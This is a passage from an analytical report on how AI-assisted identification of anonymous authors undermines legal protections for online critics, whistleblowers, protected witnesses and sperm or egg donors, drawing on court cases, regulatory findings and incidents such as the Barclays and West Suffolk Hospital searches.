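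The 1999 test required a plaintiff to list the steps it had already taken to find the defendant, so that a court order would be a last resort. The judge in Dendrite's case noticed that the company had listed none, but excused it because it could not have known about the requirement. The requirement now works against its purpose, because a plaintiff who follows it today might reasonably start by giving the anonymous posts to an AI agent. If the agent finds the right person, the plaintiff no longer needs the court's permission.

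### One plaintiff, two routes

Suppose a building company in New Jersey wants to know who runs a forum account that accuses it of faking safety inspections.

A company accused by an anonymous forum user can sue "John Doe" and ask for a subpoena to the forum. It then has to post a notice, quote the accusations, and produce evidence that they are false and have done damage. The user can hire a lawyer and oppose the request without giving a name. If the accusations are true, the company should lose. The process is also slow. Dendrite filed its complaint in May 2000 and lost its appeal in July 2001 without having learned the name of John Doe No. 3.

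Alternatively, the company can pay a few dollars to have an AI agent try to identify the user from the account's posts. The experiments showed that success depends largely on how much the user has written. Nobody tells the user or examines whether the accusations are true. The agent may also name the wrong employee, who will have no chance to correct the mistake.

| Protection | Subpoena | Private search |
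|---|---|---|
| First Amendment limits | Apply, because a judge orders the disclosure | Do not apply to a company acting alone |
| Notice to the speaker | Before disclosure | None |
| Evidence that the claim has merit | Before disclosure | Only if the company sues |
| Harassment and doxxing laws | Cover later misuse of the name | Cover later misuse, but rarely the search |
| Rules of evidence | Apply | Apply only if the company sues |

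The First Amendment restrains government, so it applies to a court order but not to a private search. According to the Dendrite opinion, the free-speech clause in New Jersey's constitution can also restrain "unreasonably restrictive and oppressive conduct by private entities". But the cases behind that phrase concerned people who wanted to hand out leaflets in shopping malls, and a judge would have to extend them considerably to cover a company that reads public posts.

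Laws against doxxing, publishing someone's identity or address to expose them to harm, usually require publication and some intent to harass or injure. Harassment and stalking laws require conduct aimed at the victim. A company that identifies an anonymous speaker and tells nobody will rarely break these laws.

If the company sues the person the agent named, it has to prove that they wrote the posts. The agent's answer is only a lead, but the company can question the defendant under oath. It is unclear whether a defendant could rely on Dendrite to refuse to answer. Many states, including New Jersey, let defendants seek early dismissal of weak lawsuits over speech and recover their legal fees. These laws replace some of the screening a judge would have done under Dendrite, but only after the company has the name.

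Public Citizen, an advocacy group that has represented anonymous defendants, told a court that some companies had sued mainly to learn their critics' names and fire any who were employees. An employer that can identify critics with AI no longer needs the lawsuit. Federal labour law still protects many private-sector workers who complain together about their conditions, but a dismissed worker has to show that the posts were the reason, and an employer who identified the author privately can claim a different reason.

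A judge applying Dendrite protects the anonymity of a speaker whose accusation is lawful. But a private search works the same way whether or not the accusation is lawful, so an honest critic may be easier to find than a liar who has posted less.

European judges must also weigh the speaker's interests before ordering disclosure. Austrian courts had ordered the publisher of the newspaper *Der Standard* to identify readers who had posted harsh comments about politicians in its online forum. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft mbH v. Austria (no. 3)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the readers were not journalistic sources and had no absolute right to anonymity. It still found a breach of freedom of expression, because the Austrian courts had not balanced the politicians' interests against the value of anonymous political debate.

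The EU's GDPR normally requires a company that works out who runs an account to inform that person within a month. American law has no general duty of this kind. But the European duty is hard to enforce, because a person the company fails to inform does not know that the search took place.

### When the government wants the name

The First Amendment binds officials, but the cases so far limit only what they may compel, and reading public posts compels nobody. The closest precedent, *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), concerned a US Army programme that kept files on lawful civilian protest, much of it compiled from news reports and public meetings. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that people who claimed only that the programme discouraged them from speaking could not sue, because they needed to show a specific harm or the threat of one. A critic who suspects that officials have run their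 posts through an AI agent would probably face the same obstacle, even after the First Choice ruling, which concerned a formal demand.

Officials who infer an anonymous speaker's name may not punish that person for protected speech, and the Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But the act has an exception for authorised law enforcement, and people who do not know that officials have identified them will find it hard to bring a claim of retaliation. Courts have treated searches of location data and other records held by companies as a separate question.

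So far the government has mostly used subpoenas. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), can issue administrative subpoenas without a judge's approval. A company can refuse to comply until a court orders it to. DHS has issued more than 185,000 of these subpoenas for all purposes since January 2025, according to *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026).

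The digital rights group EFF has compiled 15 entries on DHS demands to technology companies since 2025, mostly about people who criticised or documented immigration enforcement. The government withdrew the demands in ten of them, usually after the user went to court or the company objected. In three, the company handed over the data, which T-Mobile did on the day of the demand. Two were unresolved. EFF warns that such demands usually become public only when a user challenges one or a company discloses it, so the list probably overstates how often resistance succeeds. Reddit, which objected to several of the demands, disclosed data in response to 82 per cent of law enforcement requests in the first half of 2025, according to The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user*.

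The withdrawals also meant judges seldom ruled on whether the demands were lawful. One target had emailed an ICE lawyer to ask for "common sense and decency" in an immigrant's case. DHS withdrew its subpoena after he challenged it. He then dropped the challenge, but noted that nobody had confirmed that there were no other demands or that the government would not investigate him (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026).

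Prosecutors then turned to grand jury subpoenas, which they use to gather evidence before bringing charges. These subpoenas are secret and harder to challenge. In one case, an ICE investigator had issued a summons under a customs statute for a Reddit user's details. The day after the government withdrew the summons, it obtained a grand jury subpoena for the same information and more, according to the user's lawyers in the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026). In June 2026 Judge James Boasberg refused to block the subpoena. The user has appealed, and *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes a brief that EFF and other groups filed in support.

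Dendrite gives little help here, since there is no plaintiff whose claim a judge can test. In 2017 a federal appeals court made Glassdoor, a site where workers review their employers, identify anonymous reviewers to a grand jury. The court reasoned that a speaker had to show the investigation was in bad faith. That explains why four social media users, in a class action filed in November 2026, allege that prosecutors in Washington are running a "bad-faith" inquiry, called Investigation 18, to identify critics of immigration enforcement. Their filings point to 35 subpoenas, according to the ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). The government must reply by 14 December and Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January, according to the Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask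 ICE critics* (2026).

The government may have a legitimate interest in some of the posts. One plaintiff wrote "Burn ICE to the ground", and another user, on EFF's list, had posted an officer's address. A judge can decide whether such posts are threats or protected opinion when there is a subpoena to contest. Judges continue to limit the government's use of compulsion in related cases. In November 2026 an appeals court barred the Justice Department from searching journalists' records in a leak investigation (Tameez 2026, *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records*).

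Nearly every check in these disputes depended on a company that stood between officials and the user. Reddit told users about demands and objected to some. In the first half of 2026, prosecutors withdrew or did not pursue four grand jury subpoenas after Reddit objected. If officials infer a name from public posts, there is no company to warn the user.

Government agents do not seem to have reliably identified anonymous users with AI yet. The Intercept (2026) reported that ICE agents had tried for more than a month to identify the Reddit user in the June case before the grand jury became involved. Perhaps the account revealed little, or the agents did not use a capable AI system. The government also has less to gain from cheap inference than a private searcher does, because it can issue a subpoena at little expense and get a registration record that prosecutors can use as evidence.

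### Suing as Jane Doe

US courts normally require plaintiffs to sue in their own names, but a judge can allow a pseudonym after weighing the plaintiff's need for privacy against the public's interest in open courts and fairness to the defendant. In October 2026 a judge let the plaintiff in a sexual assault lawsuit involving Cornell University proceed as Jane Doe, citing "widespread reports of certain malicious actors' behavior", according to ABC News' *Jane Doe in Cornell lawsuit to remain anonymous* (2026).

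An order like this controls court papers and the people involved in the case, but it does not generally bind strangers who try to work out a plaintiff's name. Delaney (2026), in *Jane Doe isn't her name. That's the point*, contrasts this with Australia, where publishing anything that identifies a complainant in a sexual offence case is a crime unless the complainant or a court permits it. The United States would struggle to copy that law. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court overturned damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name after finding it in a police report.

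A litigant's pseudonym depends more on identification being expensive than the Dendrite test does. A Doe complaint has to describe events in enough detail to support the claim, and the public can usually read it. Judges could reduce the risk of identification by sealing more of these details, but that would make court proceedings less open.

### Compulsion or secrecy

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that it never promised secrecy. McIntyre handed out her leaflets in person, so anyone at the meeting could see who she was. Talley's handbills carried the name and address of an organisation. Readers have always been free to guess who wrote an anonymous pamphlet, and a law against guessing would itself restrict thought and speech. On this view, the Constitution stops the state from forcing people to identify themselves or others, and AI has not changed that. Age-verification laws raise a different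 problem. Measures such as the KIDS Act, a package of bills before Congress in June 2026 that Techdirt criticises, would remove anonymity by requiring identification, not by making it cheaper.

Courts have protected anonymity partly to prevent retaliation. In NAACP v. Alabama, the Supreme Court protected the group's membership list because disclosure would put members' jobs and safety at risk. In Dendrite v. Doe, the judges wanted to keep plaintiffs from using court procedure to "harass, intimidate or silence critics". A worker deciding whether to post about faked inspections wants to know whether the employer will find out, and has little reason to care whether a judge or an AI agent supplied the name. If the employer can find the name without a subpoena, the protection has failed in practice for that worker, even though no court has weakened the doctrine.

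Refusing a subpoena still protects someone whose posts reveal little, because the provider's record may be the only link to a name. A judge weighing a subpoena should therefore not discount a speaker's anonymity merely because software can identify other people. The judge also should not assume that refusing the subpoena will keep the speaker anonymous.

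## Case records: whistleblowers whose identity was sought

An anonymous forum user depends mainly on a judge refusing to order disclosure of their identity. An employee who reports wrongdoing at work can also rely on whistleblower statutes. Some provisions keep the reporter's name confidential. Others punish employers who retaliate, and these apply even when everyone knows who made the report.

The EU's whistleblower directive (Directive 2019/1937) protects reporters' identities and bans retaliation against them. Article 16 forbids disclosing a reporter's identity, or any information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone except the authorised staff who handle reports, unless the reporter explicitly consents. There is an exception for official investigations and court proceedings. Under Article 6(3), the ban on retaliation also protects people who reported anonymously and were later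 identified. Each member state decides whether organisations must accept anonymous reports, and *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) cites critics of this gap.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 generally bars the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from releasing information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committees of listed companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about accounting. Both acts also let employees seek compensation for retaliation.

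The confidentiality rules bind only people who receive the name or the report. A manager who works out who wrote an anonymous complaint may have disclosed nothing. The retaliation rules don't depend on secrecy, so they should still apply when whistleblowers become easier to identify. But a worker usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report, and AI may make that harder to prove.

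Many employees rely first on anonymity to protect themselves. Littler's *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* cites 2025 data from the hotline company NAVEX in which about 52 per cent of US reports were anonymous. The article, by a lawyer who advises employers, attributes this largely to fear of retaliation.

### Barclays

In June 2016 a Barclays board member received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to be a long-term shareholder. The writer criticised the bank's hiring of a senior employee and questioned how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with the man's personal history at a previous employer. A second letter with similar complaints, apparently from Barclays employees, followed three days later.

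Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, later investigated Staley's response. According to its *Final Notice* (2018), he asked the bank's security team on 28 June to find out who had written the first letter. Senior colleagues told him the next day not to try to identify the author, and he stopped. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the letter as a whistleblower's report, but did not check, and on 11 July he told the security team that he had clearance to resume.

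The team sent the envelope to a colleague in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where the sender had bought the postage and what it cost. The team tried to get video of the purchase but failed, and told Staley on 3 August that it could not identify the author. He asked whether he could reply to the letter, but there was no way to do so.

The bank's board learned of the search in early 2017 and informed its regulators. In 2018 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Staley a total of £642,430 (FCA, *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban*). New York's financial regulator separately fined the bank $15 million. Barclays also had to send the British regulators a yearly report of any attempts to identify anonymous whistleblowers, covering cases up to the end of 2020. The Bank of England described the measures as the first of their kind.

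Staley failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, and his conflict of interest made this worse, since the letter was partly about him. The search failed, so nobody suffered retaliation. It was also unclear whether the letter's author qualified for protection, because the bank's whistleblowing policy covered only employees. The FCA notes that rules requiring banks to protect "any person" who raised a concern took effect on 7 September 2016, a month after the search ended. Nobody can tell from an anonymous letter whether its author is entitled to protection, and Staley resolved that doubt in a way that allowed him to keep looking.

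### West Suffolk Hospital

In October 2018 the widower of a patient who had died at West Suffolk Hospital in England received a letter signed "Operating Theatre Staff". It blamed an anaesthetist for an error with the patient's drip and alleged that the hospital had covered up an earlier incident in which he injected himself with drugs while in charge of a patient. The earlier incident did happen, but an inquest later confirmed that he was not responsible for the drip error. *West Suffolk Review* (Outram, 2021), the official inquiry into the hospital's response, reports that all the staff Outram interviewed condemned the letter, but that she found the hospital's search for its author flawed and intimidating.

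The managers reasoned that the sender must have looked up the family's address in the patient's electronic records. Staff had opened those records more than 26,000 times, and 201 people had viewed the section with the address. The managers asked 131 of them to explain why they had opened the records, then narrowed the list to seven suspects. Nobody could explain to Outram how the managers had decided whom to leave out. The address also appeared on paper labels, and theatre staff could use some computers without a personal login, so the sender might not have been on any of the lists.

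Police had found fingerprints on the envelope, and the hospital asked all seven suspects for prints and handwriting samples. One consultant gave fingerprints, and the hospital dropped them from the list. The other six refused, even after a letter warned that refusing without giving a reason could be "evidence which implicates you". A handwriting expert compared the envelope with samples from five suspects and decided that one of the five had "more likely than not" written it, the second-weakest level on his scale. He did not know that the wider list had 131 names. A second expert disputed the result.

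The hospital then accused a consultant, whom Outram calls Dr C, of sending the letter, adding the charge to disciplinary proceedings already under way. Dr C was one of three consultants among the suspects who had raised concerns about the self-injection. Outram does not believe Dr C wrote the letter. Dr C was on sick leave from March to September 2019, and the hospital dropped the case about 20 months after opening it. All but one of the seven suspects were still distressed and angry 15 months after the search.

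The hospital paid a handwriting expert £968 and a fingerprint expert £1,512, according to Doctors' Association UK's *A finger-printing ‘witch hunt’ at West Suffolk to identify a whistleblower*, which cites *The Guardian*. Those sums exclude the executives' time and the damage to the hospital's reputation. In January 2020, inspectors lowered the hospital's leadership rating from "outstanding" to "requires improvement", partly because some staff were afraid to raise concerns.

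Both searches failed, and both came to light partly because they involved so many people. Staley needed his security team and its American contacts, and the hospital needed its suspects' cooperation. Two members of staff reported the hospital's conduct to outside bodies. A manager who gives an anonymous letter and some old staff emails to an AI system doesn't need anyone else's help.

AI might not have found either author. The hospital letter was short, and most theatre staff had probably heard about the self-injection, so neither its style nor its content pointed clearly to one person. The Barclays letter contained more clues, because fewer people would have known about events at Staley's former employer, but the bank might not have had any of the author's writing to compare with it.

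### Cases since 2024

There appears to be no documented case from 2024 to 2026 in which an employer used AI to identify a whistleblower and then punished that person. The closest is a report about OpenAI. When an article about its internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to a special version of ChatGPT that can search company documents, Slack messages and staff email. The system finds files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarises the original story in The Information. A person who leaks to the press may not legally be a whistleblower.

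The evidence about the immigration agency ICE is weaker. Its parent department signed a $15 million contract in July 2026 with ZeroFox, a company whose AI software looks for leaked data online. A memo to ICE staff said the software would protect them from doxxing. *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) cites one official who feared the agency could use the software to find whistleblowers, but it reports no instance of this.

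Lawyers for whistleblowers also say the practice is still developing. A lawyer interviewed by Outten & Golden, a firm that represents employees, expected companies to become more aggressive. The lawyer compared the present to the early years of workplace email, before employers monitored it systematically to prevent leaks. AIWI's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories* lists 22 cases at AI and technology companies, 16 of them anonymous to the public, though their employers might know who they are.

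The lack of cases is only weak evidence that employers are not using AI in this way. West Suffolk's suspects knew about the search because the hospital asked for their fingerprints, but an employee whose manager searched privately would probably never find out.

### Why employers start ahead

A company looking for an internal whistleblower starts with few candidates and already has much of the information an outsider would have to gather. Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) describes the modern workplace as heavily documented.

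The details that make a report useful often identify its author, as Staufer and colleagues illustrate with an invented company. In one version of a complaint, an employee writes that after "our group meeting" on a certain Tuesday, the head of the group poured a toxin into the sink of a named room. The word "our" narrows the possible authors to about five people. If only one of them stayed behind after the meeting, the company can identify the employee. A safer version says only that somebody poured a liquid away on some date in some room, which is too vague to investigate.

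Employers also have years of their staff's writing in emails and chat messages. *From whistleblower to threat actor* (2026), by the corporate investigations firm S-RM, describes how a client blocked messages from a persistent complainant by filtering for an unusual misspelling of "corrupt". The client only wanted to stop the messages, but someone could search old staff emails for the same misspelling.

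S-RM also reports a wave of long, implausible complaints written with chatbots, some of them malicious. Such complaints give employers more reason to find out who is sending them. S-RM advises caution about trying to identify anyone who has complained only through internal channels, because a regulator or court might regard the attempt as retaliation.

### Twenty innocent people and one author

Suppose one of a company's 2,000 staff has written an anonymous complaint, and a manager asks an AI system to compare it with everyone's emails. Assume the system flags the true author 67 per cent of the time, the recall that Lermen and colleagues' agent achieved on Hacker News users, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Neither rate comes from a test on workplace email.

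On average the system flags 1,999 × 0.01, or about 20, innocent people. It flags the author 0.67 times on average, so the chance that any one flagged person wrote the complaint is

0.67 / (0.67 + 19.99) ≈ 3 per cent

The result changes quickly if the company can first narrow the candidate pool.

| People compared | Innocent people flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is the author |
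|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 3% |
| 200 | 2 | 25% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 63% |
| 7 | 0.06 | 92% |

The figures in every row apply only if the author is among the people compared. West Suffolk's managers had little basis for assuming that the author was one of their seven suspects. If the author is not in the group, everyone the system flags is innocent, and the 92 per cent figure would make a wrong accusation look almost certainly right. A company can therefore make its search less reliable by narrowing the pool carelessly.

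A list of about 20 names, each with a 3 per cent chance of being right, could not justify dismissing anyone. But a manager can act on a suspicion without having to justify it, for example by passing someone over for promotion or choosing them first for redundancy. The manager may also already hold a grudge against someone on the list. If one of the 20 has complained before, that person may seem the obvious culprit. At West Suffolk, the consultants who had raised concerns seemed the obvious culprits.

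The company could also investigate all 20 people further. At about $100 per dossier, as with Paleka and colleagues' agent, this would cost about $2,000, less than the hospital paid its two experts. The company would then search the private lives of at least 19 employees who were not the whistleblower.

People wrongly suspected of being the whistleblower may also have weaker legal protection than the whistleblower. The EU directive covers people who report wrongdoing, those who help them, and connected third parties who could suffer retaliation, such as colleagues. Someone suspected by mistake has reported nothing and would have to argue that they count as a connected third party.

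### Proving what the employer knew

An employer must at least suspect that someone made a report to retaliate against them for it. US regulations under Sarbanes-Oxley therefore require the employee to show that the employer "knew or suspected" this. In Britain, an employee who claims unfair dismissal for whistleblowing has to persuade a tribunal that the report was the main reason for the dismissal, which is difficult if the manager credibly denies knowing about it.

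EU law is more favourable to the worker. Under Article 21 of the directive, if a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had proper grounds. But if the report was anonymous, part of the employer's defence can be that it did not know who made it.

Confidential reporting channels used to make it believable when a manager denied knowing who had complained. If only a compliance officer knew the name, a manager outside the process probably did not. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, still recommends keeping the name from others to limit the risk of retaliation and avoid tainting the investigation. With AI, a manager can infer the name from the complaint in a few minutes, and the compliance officer can still truthfully testify that nobody disclosed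 it.

Suppose an AI system puts an accountant at the top of a manager's list of suspected authors, and six months later the manager abolishes her job in a reorganisation. To bring a claim, she has to reveal that she wrote the report. Even a 3 per cent suspicion would meet the legal standard, and courts accept circumstantial evidence such as the timing, good appraisals or colleagues who kept similar jobs. But she may not know to ask for the list, because she does not know it exists.

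A search on a company system may leave better evidence than a conversation in a corridor. Illingworth points out in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (2026) that Microsoft's compliance software audits every interaction with Copilot and keeps the prompts and answers where compliance staff can search them. A court could order an employer to produce those records if they still exist. Managers who use a personal account or a model downloaded to their own computer leave no record on the employer's systems.

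The PRA could reconstruct Staley's search from a text message, emails and instructions to staff because the Barclays board had already discovered and reported it. An individual employee looking for such evidence has fewer powers than a regulator and usually less money. In the United States, the SEC could once have made up for some of this difference. Its Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to it, but Debevoise reports that the SEC now gives less priority to enforcing the rule.

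### Tools for reporters

A whistleblower could try to remove clues to their identity before sending a complaint. Staufer and colleagues built a tool that rates how revealing each word is, lets the user adjust the ratings, and replaces or generalises the risky words. A small language model then rewrites the text in a neutral style. They tested the tool on film reviews by 62 people. Software that had matched 98.81 per cent of the original reviews to the right author matched 31.22 per cent of the rewritten ones. Guessing would have been right about 1.6 per cent of the time, so the rewritten reviews still revealed a good deal about who wrote them.

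Staufer and colleagues also report that the tool preserved up to 73.1 per cent of the meaning, on a standard measure of similarity, but this was in a different setting, with a smaller model that changed the text less, so a user could not have had both results at once. On court cases the tool added an average of five names, dates or other specific details, and about one case in twenty gained the name of a person who was not in the original. An invented name in a whistleblower's report could lead to an accusation against a stranger. The tool also replaced a real whistleblower's "gray hairs" with the safe but odd phrase "grey body covering".

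The test used attack software that is now out of date, and rewriting worked less well in more recent experiments by Wen and Li and by Pham and colleagues. Users have also described chatbots identifying who wrote unpublished texts, though Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* treats these reports as anecdotes. Rewriting would not have hidden the word "our" in the sink complaint unless the tool had detected its significance.

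Whistleblowers who rewrite a complaint with a public chatbot create a new record of it. Outten & Golden (2025) warns that the chatbot's provider may store what they type and that a court might order the provider to hand it over, possibly to the company they are reporting. Running a model on a personal computer avoids this risk.

Richter and Kusner, in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method adds random noise to a running count of reports, so that an observer cannot be sure whether any particular report is in the total. The guarantee limits how much one report can change the probability of anything the observer might see:

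|P(result, if the person reported) − P(result, if they did not)| ≤ δ

If δ is 0.05, a total that appears 30 per cent of the time when someone has reported would still appear at least 25 per cent of the time if they had not. Richter and Kusner prove that their method can be much more accurate than randomised response, an older technique that sometimes replaces a person's true answer with a random one. The advantage is greatest when the differences between counts are large compared with the noise. The method could help an auditor find out which department attracts the most complaints. The noise can easily hide a single complaint, but the guarantee covers only the count, so it does not disguise a written account of what happened.

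*Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a reporting system designed from the requirements of the EU directive. The system checks that people are entitled to report, then lets them use pseudonyms, with controlled ways of revealing an identity. Several organisations share responsibility for running it, so users need not trust any single one. It also keeps an auditable record of how staff handle each report. If that record shows who opened a report, it could help a worker prove that a particular manager had read it. But someone has to read a complaint to investigate it, and whoever reads it can also give it to an AI system.

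Psst.org, a non-profit service, tries to reduce how much any one person has to disclose. Employees can deposit information in an encrypted safe, and the service looks for colleagues at the same organisation with similar concerns. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reports that Psst.org received about 100 requests for support in its first year and that 55 employees put information in the safe. Psst.org has found at least one match. When several employees each contribute part of an account, no one can identify a single source by asking who knew all of it, but this does not help an employee who is the only witness.

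## Case records: protected witnesses and anonymous donors

A whistleblower whose name gets out can still sue the employer for retaliation, but a witness who has testified against a drug cartel may be killed, so the US government moves such witnesses to new homes under new names. This protection depends on faces being hard to trace. It still appears to hold, although face search and surveillance data threaten it. Clinics promised sperm and egg donors anonymity when DNA was hard to trace, but that anonymity has largely gone because so many of the donors' relatives have bought DNA tests.

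### A new name in a new town

Congress authorised the Witness Security Program in 1970 and amended it in 1984. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General may relocate a witness in a case about organised crime or another serious offence if someone is likely to attack the witness or obstruct their testimony. Relatives and close associates can qualify too. Many witnesses have criminal records, so officials must first weigh the value of the testimony against the danger to the witness's new neighbours.

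The government can provide identity documents, housing, a payment for living expenses, transport for the family's furniture and help with finding work. Every adult signs an agreement that includes a promise to take all necessary steps to avoid detection. The Attorney General can end protection for someone who substantially breaks the agreement, and no court can review that decision.

Anyone who knowingly passes on information received from the Attorney General about a protected person, without permission, faces a $5,000 fine, five years in prison, or both. The offence does not appear to cover someone who works out a witness's identity independently, although threatening or attacking a witness is a separate and much more serious crime. The government's own file is not completely confidential either. Police can get a witness's identity if they are investigating the witness for a serious crime,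 and the Attorney General may give it to someone the witness owes money under a court judgment.

The forms of help listed in the statute suggest how lawmakers expected someone to search for a witness. New documents defeat a search for the old name, and a distant home separates the witness from people who might recognise them. The list does not address photographs, because in 1984 a stranger could not use one to search the whole country. But the statute requires the Attorney General to do whatever is necessary to protect the witness, so the programme could pay to remove old pictures without new legislation.

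### What the safety record covers

According to the U.S. Marshals Service's *Witness Security*, the programme has protected more than 19,250 witnesses and family members since 1971. The service says that no participant who followed the guidelines has been harmed or killed "while under the active protection" of the marshals. This claim excludes anyone who broke the rules, left or was expelled. The same page and the U.S. Marshals Service's *Witness Security 2024* (2023) also make the claim without the condition about active protection, but the narrower wording is safer to rely on.

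Even the narrower claim is impressive for a programme that hides people from violent organisations, but it is much weaker evidence of protection against current technology. The service's fact sheets put the total number of people who have joined at approximately 19,100 in October 2023, almost 19,250 a year later (U.S. Marshals Service, 2024) and almost 19,300 in October 2025 (U.S. Marshals Service, 2025). Only about 200 people, or 1 per cent of the total, therefore joined in those two years. Most of the others entered when a searcher had no practical way to look for a face online. They are exposed to today's tools as well, but the claim no longer covers those who have left active protection.

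The claim also counts only harm, so if a criminal group found a witness and the marshals moved the family in time, the record would still show a success. The number of emergency moves would be better evidence of how well new identities work, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) keeps any matter concerning the programme secret unless a senior official directs its disclosure. Outsiders cannot find out how many families have had to move again, how many people have left the programme or what happened to them afterwards. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since an account of how someone found a witness would help the next searcher, but it also means that the programme could become much less safe before the public had any evidence of it.

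### The cartel's hacker

The best official evidence about the threat comes from another agency. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) examined how the FBI protects its staff, sources and operations from "ubiquitous technical surveillance", the FBI's term for the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people with things, events or places. The data comes from cameras, phones, payments, travel records and online activity.

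In 2018, while the FBI was working on the El Chapo drug trafficking case, someone connected to his cartel told an agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker had watched the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out people of interest, including an FBI official. He obtained the official's call records and location data, and used the city's cameras to see whom the official met. According to the case agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

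The account is partly second-hand, and the audit gives two versions of it. The main text says that the cartel killed some of these people, while an appendix says it used the information to "intimidate and/or kill" them. The audit doesn't describe any of them as a relocated witness. The hacker was a paid specialist working years before today's AI agents, so the case shows that criminal groups were willing to pay for identification even when it was expensive.

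In another of the audit's examples, the head of a crime family suspected that an employee was an FBI informant and checked the employee's call log for numbers linked to law enforcement. He needed little technology because he already had a suspect, much like an employer looking for a whistleblower among a few staff.

The inspector general concluded that commercial technology has made such methods easier for less sophisticated criminals to use. A 2022 memorandum reproduced in the audit lists facial recognition among the advances responsible. The FBI's Counterintelligence Division had already studied in detail how surveillance could expose a typical case, but when the auditors asked a later FBI-wide team for its own analysis, they received one page of general questions, which the FBI said was only an outline. The FBI neither agreed nor disagreed with the audit's four recommendations, but promised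 corrective action.

The audit does not assess the marshals, who may be better prepared. Leaked government files can also expose witnesses without any inference. Biometric Update's *Law enforcement warned of existential threat from ubiquitous technical surveillance* describes ransomware attacks on police networks from Kansas to Louisiana that exposed witness information and other records.

### Old faces under new names

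Witness protection officials anticipated the problem. They were discussing biometrics, the measurement of physical features such as faces, as early as 2006, according to a course report from CEPOL, the EU's police training agency. Phil Kowalick, who ran Australia's federal programme for ten years, warned in 2015 that a chance photograph on social media could connect a witness's old and new names, according to MediaPost's *Social Media Threatens Witness Protection Programs* (2015).

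The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)9 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2022) updated guidance from 2005 partly for this reason. It recognises that biometric technology may expose protected witnesses, and its examples of protective measures include "deletion of digital identity" alongside relocation and a new name. This goes further than the American list, but the recommendation does not bind governments, and deletion cannot remove every copy saved by strangers. The EU also bans building face databases by untargeted scraping, which a Bundestag research paper discusses, but in practice the ban does not constrain criminal groups.

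In *Exposed*, an opinion article from December 2025, the former UK biometrics commissioner Fraser Sampson argues that new identities have become much harder to provide. People with new identities have to pass the checks that banks and online services increasingly use to detect impersonation, and staying off social media can look suspicious. Sampson gives no example of a witness traced this way, and he is a director of Facewatch, a facial recognition company.

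The closest documented case is that of a fugitive, Daniela Klette, whom German police suspected of terrorism as a member of the Red Army Faction and who had been in hiding for about thirty years. Biometric Update's *Police set facial recognition on collision course with AI Act in Germany* reports that journalists found her with an online face-search tool, and that police later arrested her in Berlin with the help of local sources. A protected witness should be harder to find, because Klette had no government programme supplying genuine documents or advising her about photographs. Still, her case shows that a person who has lived under a false name for decades can be matched to an old photograph.

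Official help is not always careful, either. The Independent's *Undercover police officers left ‘fearing for their lives’ after Facebook posts* reports that Avon and Somerset Police in England appeared to have put some of its own retired undercover officers at risk through images posted on Facebook. The images were removed after a complaint.

Face search produces lookalikes as well as correct matches. If software confuses one pair of faces in a million, searching 300 million faces would return about 300 wrong people, and a careless searcher could endanger any of them. Someone has had to check those results by hand. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could automatically research a matched person's online identity, background and associates. The tool is a prototype, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used one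 like it against a protected witness.

The inequality from the opening section helps to explain why falling costs may matter less here than better odds. Suppose a criminal group would pay $1 million to find a witness, and a search costs $100,000 but succeeds only once in 200 attempts. The expected gain is $5,000, so the search is not worth making. If the chance of success rises to one in ten, the expected gain is $100,000, and the search is worth making even if its cost falls only to $90,000. These figures are invented, but they fit the cartel's behaviour. The cartel had enough money to hire a hacker, but a search of the nation's faces was not available at any price in 1984.

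### How donor anonymity ended

Clinics used to promise many sperm and egg donors that the children would never learn their names. Parents typically received a donor number and a short description, perhaps including the donor's height and education. The name stayed in the clinic's file, and the child had no other practical way to find it.

Consumer DNA tests created another way to identify anonymous donors. A customer receives a list of other customers who share some of their DNA, with an estimate of how closely each is related to them. A cousin's test may be enough to find a donor who has never taken one.

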